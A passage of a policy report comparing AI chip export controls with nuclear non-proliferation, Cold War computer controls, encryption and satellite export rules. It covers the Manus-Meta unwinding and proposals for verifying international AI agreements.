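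China opened an investigation into whether Manus's sale to Meta broke its rules on foreign investment and technology exports. In March 2026 it barred two of Manus's three co-founders from leaving the country, according to Barchart's *Meta Is Unwinding Its $2 Billion Deal With Manus*. On 27 April the state planning agency ordered everyone involved to withdraw from the deal. Artvoice's *Manus Was Meta's $2 Billion AI Deal And China Just Killed It* (2026) notes that the agency's one-line statement did not name Meta or give reasons.

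Meta complied, and by June it had cut Manus's staff off from its internal systems, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August Manus told users it was returning to independent operation and would delete some data created since the purchase, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus's founders had been discussing raising $1 billion to help buy the company back.

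China could enforce its order against a Singaporean company and an American buyer because two of the founders were in China. Meta also risked losing business there, since advertisers based in China provided about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. Manus had not trained a leading model of its own, and at its launch it ran largely on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. China was therefore mainly keeping engineers and a successful product from going to an American company, and warning other founders that moving to Singapore would not free them from Chinese rules.

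That warning may also work against China, because founders who expect to sell to an American company now have a reason to start their companies abroad, before Beijing can treat their technology as Chinese.

### Effects on American and allied policy

The affiliates rule is the clearest case of Chinese controls changing American policy. The United States suspended it in direct exchange for rare earths, although BIS had said the rule was needed to close a loophole. There is also some evidence that China's controls on minerals affected sales of AI chips. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said allowing Nvidia to sell the H20 to China again was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. The Trump administration had other reasons to permit the sales, so China's controls may have affected the timing more than the decision.

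After Busan, the two governments seemed to have a tacit bargain in which China supplied minerals and the United States held off on new technology restrictions, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. The American rule of November 2026 broke that bargain. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Although Beijing had a lot to lose, it extended its suspension of the mineral ban eight days after the rule came out.

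China may be saving its strongest measures for the January deadline. It may also have decided that another cutoff would do it too much harm, by inviting more tariffs and giving foreign buyers more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. The threat of losing Chinese minerals did not deter Washington from issuing the rule. It did not seem to deter Congress either, which in early December was preparing to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines by law.

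The effect on allies is mixed. The Dutch government suspended its order on Nexperia but kept its export licensing of ASML's machines. The shortages gave European governments a reason to avoid further disputes with China and carmakers a reason to find suppliers that China cannot cut off.

How long China keeps its bargaining power depends on how quickly others can replace its refineries and magnet factories. Trump said in November that the United States would catch up on rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker considers that too optimistic and expects China to dominate until at least 2030. Gallium may be easier to replace, because aluminium refineries in other countries can recover it as a by-product. Foreign companies probably have a better chance of building enough refineries and magnet factories by the early 2030s than China has of replacing ASML's most advanced machines.

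## Nuclear technology: supply in return for inspection

China and the United States have been trading minerals for restraint on technology a few months at a time. A similar trade in nuclear technology has lasted since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let inspectors check, and in return they can buy reactors and fuel. Several proposals for controlling AI chips borrow from this arrangement.

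### The treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

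In return, every member has an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members must help each other do so. The treaty also requires negotiations in good faith on disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons, which other members have complained about for decades. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

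The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration against their own measurements. They seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces to collect dust, because a few particles of highly enriched uranium can reveal secret work. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters. After Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information.

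Inspectors can report that a country is not cooperating, but they cannot force it to cooperate. Iran suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and it still keeps inspectors out of the damaged ones. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against the decision and can veto any council action.

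### Suppliers' lists and American agreements

The NPT forbids members to sell nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA inspects the material. But it doesn't list the equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, keeps a "trigger list" of items such as reactors and centrifuges whose sale triggers the inspection requirement. A second list covers goods that also have non-nuclear industrial uses. Since 1992 the group's members have generally refused to sell trigger-list items to any country, other than the five nuclear powers, that does not accept inspection of all its nuclear activities.

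Members apply the lists through their own export laws. Changes to the lists require consensus, so any member can block one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the IAEA does not enforce export controls. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA could inspect data centres, but it would depend on governments to stop chip sales.

The United States also requires a cooperation agreement under Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act before American companies can export reactors or fuel. It has negotiated these agreements with 50 countries, the IAEA and Taiwan, according to National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation*. The buyer normally needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material it receives, and the United States can demand the material back if the buyer tests a nuclear bomb. Congress has 90 days to review each agreement. BIS can approve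 a chip sale without congressional review, but the AI OVERWATCH Act would change that.

### India's 34 years outside

India, which never joined the NPT, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada then ended nuclear cooperation with India, and other suppliers gradually did the same. India built its own reactors and tested more bombs in 1998. But it was short of uranium, and by 2008 its power reactors were running at about half their capacity. The embargo limited India's electricity more than its weapons, since a bomb programme needs much less uranium than a fleet of power reactors.

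By then the United States wanted closer ties with India and asked the suppliers' group to exempt it. RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) reported that the group failed to agree in August 2008. The group adopted the exemption two weeks later. India had committed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and adopt the group's export lists. It kept its weapons, and 8 of the 22 power reactors in its separation plan stayed closed to inspectors.

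WILPF, an international women's peace organisation, said the exemption violated the NPT and that the United States had put "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that objected. The complaint about fairness is hard to answer, because countries such as Brazil and South Africa had given up nuclear weapons work and accepted full inspection, and India then got access to much the same supplies without doing either. But the exemption did bring inspectors into reactors that had stayed closed to them through 34 years of embargo.

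### The UAE's reactors

Most power reactors need uranium that is about 3% to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both, so a country that enriches its own reactor fuel could also make material for a bomb. In its 2009 cooperation agreement with the United States, the UAE gave up both enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel) and accepted the Additional Protocol. American officials called these terms the "gold standard". A South Korean company then built four reactors at Barakah, which supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

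The UAE gave up little of immediate use, since it had no enrichment plant and could buy fuel from several countries. Saudi Arabia held out for better terms. The agreement it signed with Washington in July 2026 neither prohibits enrichment nor requires the Additional Protocol, according to NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). It is expected to take effect in December, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states.

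The 2009 agreement promised the UAE terms at least as favourable as those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons, so the UAE now has grounds to reopen it. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear specialist at Harvard, told NPR that Iran would also be less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to. The United States could face the same problem with its Gulf chip agreements, as each new buyer could ask for the concessions given to earlier ones.

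### Urenco's sealed centrifuges

Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, grew out of a 1970 treaty between Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. In 1992, before Urenco built a plant in New Mexico, the three governments signed a treaty with the United States so that the conditions governing the company in Europe would also apply there. The centrifuges arrive as sealed units, so the plant's operators can run them without learning how to make them. Urenco later moved its know-how into a separate technology company, which it owns equally with a French firm, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

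Sealing the centrifuges did not protect the places that designed and made them. In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. He translated secret German documents about centrifuges and visited the plant at Almelo. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions about Khan, but in December 1975 Khan left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers. Pakistan used these to build its enrichment programme and tested nuclear bombs in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

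The Netherlands was a NATO member with strong reasons to keep its centrifuge designs secret, but Khan, a subcontractor's employee, still took them out of the country. Chipmaking has the same weakness. ASML said in 2023 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. The risk is greater for model weights, because a thief can run the model as soon as they have enough chips, whereas Pakistan had to buy parts and work for years before it could use Khan's designs to make bomb material.

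Urenco's partners also have unequal rights. In 2026 Britain asked the company to support a military enrichment programme. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains that the 1970 treaty restricts military use by countries without nuclear weapons and by the partners' joint companies, but not by Britain acting alone.

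### Uranium and chips compared

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Enriched uranium and plutonium; uranium ore is fairly common | Advanced chips, and the factories and machines that make them |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight, and they know roughly how much makes a bomb | Yes, one by one, but no fixed number makes a dangerous model |
| Can outsiders see how it is used? | Partly: dust samples can reveal the level of enrichment | Barely: power and cooling can reveal a large data centre but not what it computes |
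| How fast does it age? | Half of a stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years | Newer chips outclass it within a few years |
| Who owns it? | Mostly governments and closely regulated power companies | Mostly private companies |
| What do restricted countries receive? | A treaty right to peaceful technology, if they accept inspection | Nothing by right, though some negotiate access |

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI capabilities have no equivalent to nuclear material, so an "IAEA for AI" might copy the institution without the measurements that make it work. Supporters reply that inspectors can count chips instead. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, calls computing power one of the most promising targets for verification, because nobody can yet reliably check a model's inner workings. Counting chips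 answers only part of the objection, because the computation needed to train an equally capable model keeps falling, while the amount of uranium in a bomb changes little from year to year.

AI chips become outdated quickly, which helps inspectors. A hidden cluster falls behind new chips within a few years, whereas a government can keep hidden bomb material for generations. Better training methods would offset some of that loss, because they also work on old chips.

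The main difference between chip controls and the NPT is that the treaty lets a country qualify for supplies by accepting inspection. No inspection that China could accept would entitle it to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. China's position is closer to India's between 1974 and 2008, and like India it has responded by building its own industry.

### An international agency for AI

On 22 September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called on UN members to consider a new body that would set AI standards and verify compliance. The signatories included Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Netherlands and Singapore are important hosts, but the body could not monitor most of the world's AI computing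 power without American and Chinese cooperation.

In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) argues that the UN should have technical staff who examine AI laboratories' work, as the IAEA does for nuclear plants. Britain and the United States already test leading models under voluntary agreements with developers, and he asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance.

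Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building an agency in stages. Trial audits of data centres would come late and cover only the largest clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, goes much further. Its draft treaty would gather AI chips into monitored facilities and limit training, with monitoring beginning at clusters of just 16 H100s. Owners could keep using their chips under inspection, much as a country without nuclear weapons can keep a reactor.

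### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws on both nuclear deterrence and non-proliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their view, a state close to building "superintelligence", meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would alarm its rivals, which might expect that state to dominate them or to lose control of the system.

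Rivals could respond by spying on the project, then secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, they could openly hack the power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think expecting such attacks would deter any state from trying for a monopoly, and they call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

Their non-proliferation plan is aimed mainly at terrorists and small hostile states, and would "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence identifying the chips and the buyer, and trusted owners would report every resale or move. Officials would inspect more often, check camera feeds from data centres and confirm that owners had scrapped their old chips. The chips could also check their location and stop working unless they regularly received electronic permission.

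Under the deterrence plan, a state would have to attack first, relying on its spies' judgement of how close a rival's model was to superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence largely avoids this weakness because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, which could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

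The strikes on Iran in June 2025 make that answer less convincing. They damaged Iran's nuclear sites, but they also led Iran to shut out the inspectors who could have told other governments what was left. Sabotaging a data centre could likewise leave the attacker knowing less about its rival's remaining chips.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how well inspectors could enforce limits on AI hardware. They think it is feasible to track newly made chips, because so few factories make them, and to prevent misuse at known sites, by cutting the power if necessary. Finding chips that are already hidden is the hardest part.

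Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner does not establish its location, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips.

Satellites are good at detecting large data centres. One automated system recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, and the four it misclassified were all smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10 megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, which need large and conspicuous cooling equipment. A thousand H100s can use the kind of cooling found on a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres is therefore true only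 of large, undisguised ones. The sites that satellites reliably find hold about 600 times as many H100s as the draft treaty's threshold of 16.

The problem grows as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model needs a cluster of 100,000 H100s today, and the requirement halves every year:

100,000 ÷ 2⁴ = 6,250

After four years, the cluster would be small enough for satellites to miss. Tracking new chips from the factory is the best available defence. If it works, hidden clusters cannot grow, and their chips eventually wear out. But a government that expected such a treaty could hide chips before it took effect, and China could make more at home unless inspectors also had access to its factories.

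### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who know where a cluster is still need to find out what it is doing. A simple approach uses the records that cloud companies keep for billing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they report each customer's total computation to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year:

Computation = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

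For a customer that uses 700 H100s at 40% of their top 16-bit speed for 90 days:

989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million × 700 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about two-thirds of what DeepSeek used to train V3. If every operator reported to BIS, officials could also work out the total use of a Chinese company that had spread its rentals over several data centres to stay under the November 2026 limit, unless it had used a different name at each one.

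An operator might also falsify its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to catch a government that lies about a large cluster. Security features in the chips could log their work, while separate devices could record the data passing between chips or measure their power use. The other methods rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

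Governments could start using the methods based on people fairly soon, though these would work less well where staff were loyal or afraid. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. One obstacle is that neither side would trust a recording device whose processor came from the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both could trust to record a cluster's traffic, but it would not reveal undeclared clusters.

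Developers would worry about inspectors stealing their secrets. Belfield recalls that the same worry led American drug companies to lobby in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty on biological weapons. Nuclear inspectors can measure the uranium going into and out of a centrifuge plant without learning how the centrifuges work. But in an AI data centre, the data and code going in and the model coming out are the secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that a small computer cluster secured by both sides could analyse the records while keeping the underlying data confidential. Nobody has yet tested this between rival governments.

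Simpler checks could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring of everything entering and leaving a data centre would take less than two years to prepare. American and Soviet inspectors monitored missile factories in a similar way. Such monitoring would stop an owner from secretly removing chips, but it would not show what the chips computed.

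### What rivals might accept

At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international safety standards, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for stronger verification (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, which falls far short of inspection.

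Rivals have accepted inspectors before, though slowly. The Soviet Union long refused them, and the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence. Baker and colleagues think a serious AI accident or attack could speed up agreement on AI, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear agreements. Robert Trager (2026), an Oxford specialist in AI governance, sees little hope for a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now. Writing in *Foreign Affairs*, he proposes an international standards body modelled on those for global finance.

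The United States could test a nuclear-style bargain without waiting for China. Malaysian and Indian data centres could get chips on easier terms if they accepted regular inspections and reported each customer's computation. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could allow more sales than restrictions on whole countries. American officials would have to carry out the inspections at first, and host governments might accept that more readily if the promised supply did not depend on who was president.

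## Cold War computers, encryption and satellites

In 1987 the United States agreed to sell India a supercomputer on condition that it could inspect and guard the machine and limit what Indian scientists did with it. The sale was part of decades of controls on civilian technology, which began with machines bound for the Soviet bloc and later extended to encryption software and satellites.

### CoCom

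In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO could not match the Soviet side in troop numbers, so it relied on better technology, which it tried to keep to itself. CoCom eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It kept separate lists for arms, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses.

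CoCom had no treaty. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) calls it a "gentlemen's understanding", and according to a document released by the CIA, its decisions were unanimous but not legally binding. Members enforced the lists through their own laws. Unanimity made the lists hard to change. The United States could block a French request to sell Moscow a listed computer, and France could stop the United States from adding a computer to a list.

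The Soviet bloc fell far behind in computing. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) cites a joint American and Russian study from 1991, which found that Russian manufacturers could not yet match Intel's 386 processor, by then common in American desktop computers. But Soviet central planning would have held the industry back even without an embargo, so nobody can say how much of the gap CoCom caused.

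A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that American export controls cost the country 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year, according to Multinational Monitor (1987). The $9 billion was about 0.2% of the economy, and the estimate included controls that America's allies did not share.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1980 the Soviet Union looked for machines that could cut very smooth submarine propellers, which make less noise. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, wanted the $17 million contract for four of them. It worked with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker that supplied the computer controls, to pass the machines off as a less advanced type, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The machines were delivered between 1982 and 1984. CoCom learned of them only at the end of 1985, when a Japanese trader who had worked on the deal wrote to it.

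A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000, less than a thousandth of the contract's value, and gave two executives suspended sentences. The Japanese government banned the company from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, toughened its export law and doubled the number of investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. Many in Congress thought this far too lenient. The Senate voted to ban most imports from the whole Toshiba group for two to five years, and the Reagan administration threatened a veto, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. A narrower law passed in 1988. For three years, it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and stopped the US government from buying from either parent group.

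The administration had argued that mandatory penalties would make allies less willing to cooperate. Japan protested that policing its exports was its own job, but it had tightened its law under American pressure before the penalties took effect, much as the Dutch later took over the licensing of older ASML machines. The MATCH Act would put similar pressure on allies whose rules are weaker than American ones, even if their companies have broken no law.

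The military damage is uncertain. An anti-submarine expert quoted in an article held by the Reagan Library expected the United States to spend billions of dollars adapting to quieter Soviet submarines. But Toshiba's four machines explain only part of why the submarines became quieter. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. The Soviet navy had also learned from an American spy, John Walker, how easily the United States could hear its submarines.

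Controls on chipmaking machines could fail in the same way, since one dishonest supplier in one allied country was enough to defeat the embargo. A smuggled lithography machine would be less useful than a smuggled milling machine, though, because lithography machines need regular service from their maker's engineers.

### A Cray for India

India wanted American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that India would use them to design nuclear weapons or let the Soviet Union study them. The officials first asked for Americans to operate the machine and carry out surprise inspections, but reportedly dropped both demands after India objected that they infringed its sovereignty, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

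Under the 1987 agreement, India got a Cray XMP-14 instead of the two-processor XMP-24 it had asked for. The computer went to a weather centre in New Delhi, where it stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). India could not use it for space or nuclear research. The security seems to have worked. The Times of India reported in 1992 that the centre had turned away engineers who brought "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and missiles.

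A second sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, failed. Cray built the $10 million computer, but the US government spent two years arguing over safeguards and India gave up in December 1992. *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints Stuart Auerbach's March 1993 Washington Post article on the sale. India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, widely available computers. The latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though much less powerful than Cray's best. A Param cost $350,000, and its 14 buyers included two Russian research institutes.

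Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, said India's need to build its own machine, the Param, showed that refusing to sell it a Cray was right. He told Auerbach that a buyer's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell him an assault rifle. But India could use the Param for nuclear work and sell it to anyone, while the Cray would have come with guards and usage rules. The denial was also short-lived, since IBM installed a supercomputer at the same institute in 1994 and had made it about four times as fast by June 1997, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*. India tested nuclear bombs in 1998, and no public evidence shows whether the refusal to sell the Cray delayed them.

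The United States kept using such safeguards. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out standard terms for supercomputers sold to countries such as China and India. The owner must keep two years of usage logs, let American officials inspect the site and the programs at short notice, and get permission before allowing remote access. BIS therefore controlled remote use of some exported computers long before its November 2026 rule. It did so through licence conditions that the buyer accepted, which gave it a firmer legal basis than it has over Malaysian data centres that bought their chips without a licence.

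### Limits that doubled every year

Early supercomputers were easy to control because they were large, few companies made them, and buyers needed long-term help from the manufacturer, as Johnston points out. The United States and Japan, the only major producers, agreed on joint safeguards in 1984. By the end of the decade, ordinary processors were catching up with supercomputers.

In the 1990s the US government measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table gives the level above which a computer needed a licence. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The figures from 1996 onwards are for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India. Military buyers there faced lower limits until 2000.

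| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000, and under the 1996 limit many of them would have needed a licence for export to China.

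Officials had trouble deciding which level of performance was dangerous. In 1999 they concluded that "no definitive line" separated computers by military importance, according to a statement published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. Simulating a nuclear explosion also requires secret data from real tests, so a faster computer helped China, which had such data, more than a country that had never tested a bomb.

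The GAO, Congress's audit agency, accepted that technology was moving fast but criticised how officials raised the limits. GAO's *Export Controls* found that the Stanford study behind the 1996 increase lacked evidence that exports of the computers could not be controlled. Enforcement was also weak. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and a Chinese military institute bought a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor. China returned it in 1997. By January 2002 the United States was about 700 inspections behind schedule.

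In 2006 BIS abandoned MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure gave too much credit to clusters of cheap processors, and counted operations on short numbers that could double a computer's score without helping much with scientific work. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits:

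Adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and suited weapons research, and 0.3 for other processors. Under the new limit of 0.75, an ordinary cluster needed no licence if it performed up to 2.5 trillion operations a second, but the threshold for a vector machine was only about 0.83 trillion. BIS chose this limit partly because China had already built fast clusters from ordinary parts.

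AI training relies heavily on operations on short numbers, which BIS stopped counting in 2006, so BIS needed another measure for its 2022 chip controls. Performance limits have to be revised when officials become concerned about a different use, as well as when new products get faster. The argument against controlling products that buyers can get from foreign suppliers has also returned, since Huawei's 910C chip scores more than twice the main limit for AI chips. That argument is weaker than it was for desktop computers, because Huawei cannot yet meet demand even in China.

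### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government treated most encryption products as weapons for export purposes, because their spread would make it harder for intelligence agencies to read foreign messages. From 1992 it let companies export ordinary software with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found no technical basis for that limit and described it as probably a political compromise.

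An attacker can break such a code by trying every key. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this on one $83,000 computer that tested 830,000 keys a second:

2⁴⁰ ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or about 15 days

The student found the key after eight days. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a special-purpose machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

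The US government first offered to allow exports of encryption with longer keys if the products included "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key that police can obtain with legal authority. Companies and privacy groups objected, and officials gradually gave up the idea. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* traces these policy changes.

| Date | What companies could export |
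|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | 40-bit software; stronger products mainly for banks and American-controlled companies |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products if the maker promised to develop key recovery; any length with key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise |
| January 2000 | Any key length for most buyers, after a technical review |

Seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism remained excluded.

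By then encryption software had already spread abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared on computers in other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His supporters later printed PGP's source code, the instructions programmers write, and shipped the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned them into computers. American rules allowed this because they did not cover printed books. When another programmer, Philip Karn, asked to export a book of encryption code and a diskette containing the same code, the State Department allowed the book but refused the diskette.

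Karn, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger each sued, arguing that the controls violated freedom of speech. Karn lost his first case. In May 1999 an appeals court ruled for Bernstein, but it withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the January 2000 rules came out before it could do so. Another appeals court held in Junger's case that source code is protected speech, but accepted that national security might still justify limits on it. The courts added to the pressure on the government, but no final ruling struck down the controls.

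Controlling sales could not stop encryption software from spreading, because anyone abroad with a single copy could make millions more at almost no cost. The government had no factory to monitor and no shipment to seize, and PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer. Foreign experts could also write their own software. In October 2000 the American government chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, for its new encryption standard.

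The export controls slowed the spread of encryption for a while. The National Research Council judged in 1996 that they had a real effect because American products dominated the market and few foreign ones had encryption built in. The controls did not affect major powers' own systems. Encryption was also little used inside the United States, so the controls don't fully explain its slow spread abroad.

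Forecasts of tens of billions of dollars in lost sales came from companies that wanted looser rules. The harm to security is easier to establish. Many websites still supported the weak export versions of encryption long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

Open model weights resemble PGP because anyone can copy them. Closed weights are easier to protect while only a few companies hold them, and running the largest models takes many expensive chips. The free-speech argument may also be weaker for weights, because programmers can read source code to learn how it works, but people can learn little from reading billions of numbers.

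### Satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Loral helped investigate the failure, as another American company, Hughes, had done after an accident the year before. Allegations that the two companies had given China useful missile technology led the House of Representatives to set up a committee under Christopher Cox in 1998, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount. Both companies later paid to settle the government's charges.

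Congress responded by moving communications satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's arms list in March 1999. The change applied to sales to allies as well as to China. Companies needed approval even for detailed technical discussions with European customers, and a foreign satellite with one American part from the arms list came under American control. The president could not reverse the transfer because Congress had written it into law.

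The Satellite Industry Association put the American share of world satellite-manufacturing revenue at about 63% before the change and about 42% in the following years. Another widely quoted estimate is that the share fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The figures depend on the years chosen, because customers ordered only about 20 large satellites in a typical year. Demand also collapsed after the telecommunications bust of 2000, and European manufacturers had become stronger competitors.

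Estimates of the money lost differ too. The Aerospace Industries Association put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. A government survey of American space companies found about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or $590 million a year, around 1% of the industry's revenue. The survey is the better guide to the rules' effect because it asked companies which sales they had lost because of the controls, though companies had an interest in giving high figures. The rules probably caused a substantial part of the decline in market share, but much less than all of it.

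European companies also started to advertise that their products had no American parts. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, sold satellites it described as free of components on the American arms list, and China launched one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007. The description turned out to be doubtful. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports of electronic parts, some of which had gone into such satellites, and Thales Alenia dropped the product line.

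The Defense and State Departments concluded in 2012 that most communications satellites could be removed from the arms list without harming national security. Congress restored the president's power to move them, and they returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014. The ban on sending them to China or launching them there remained.

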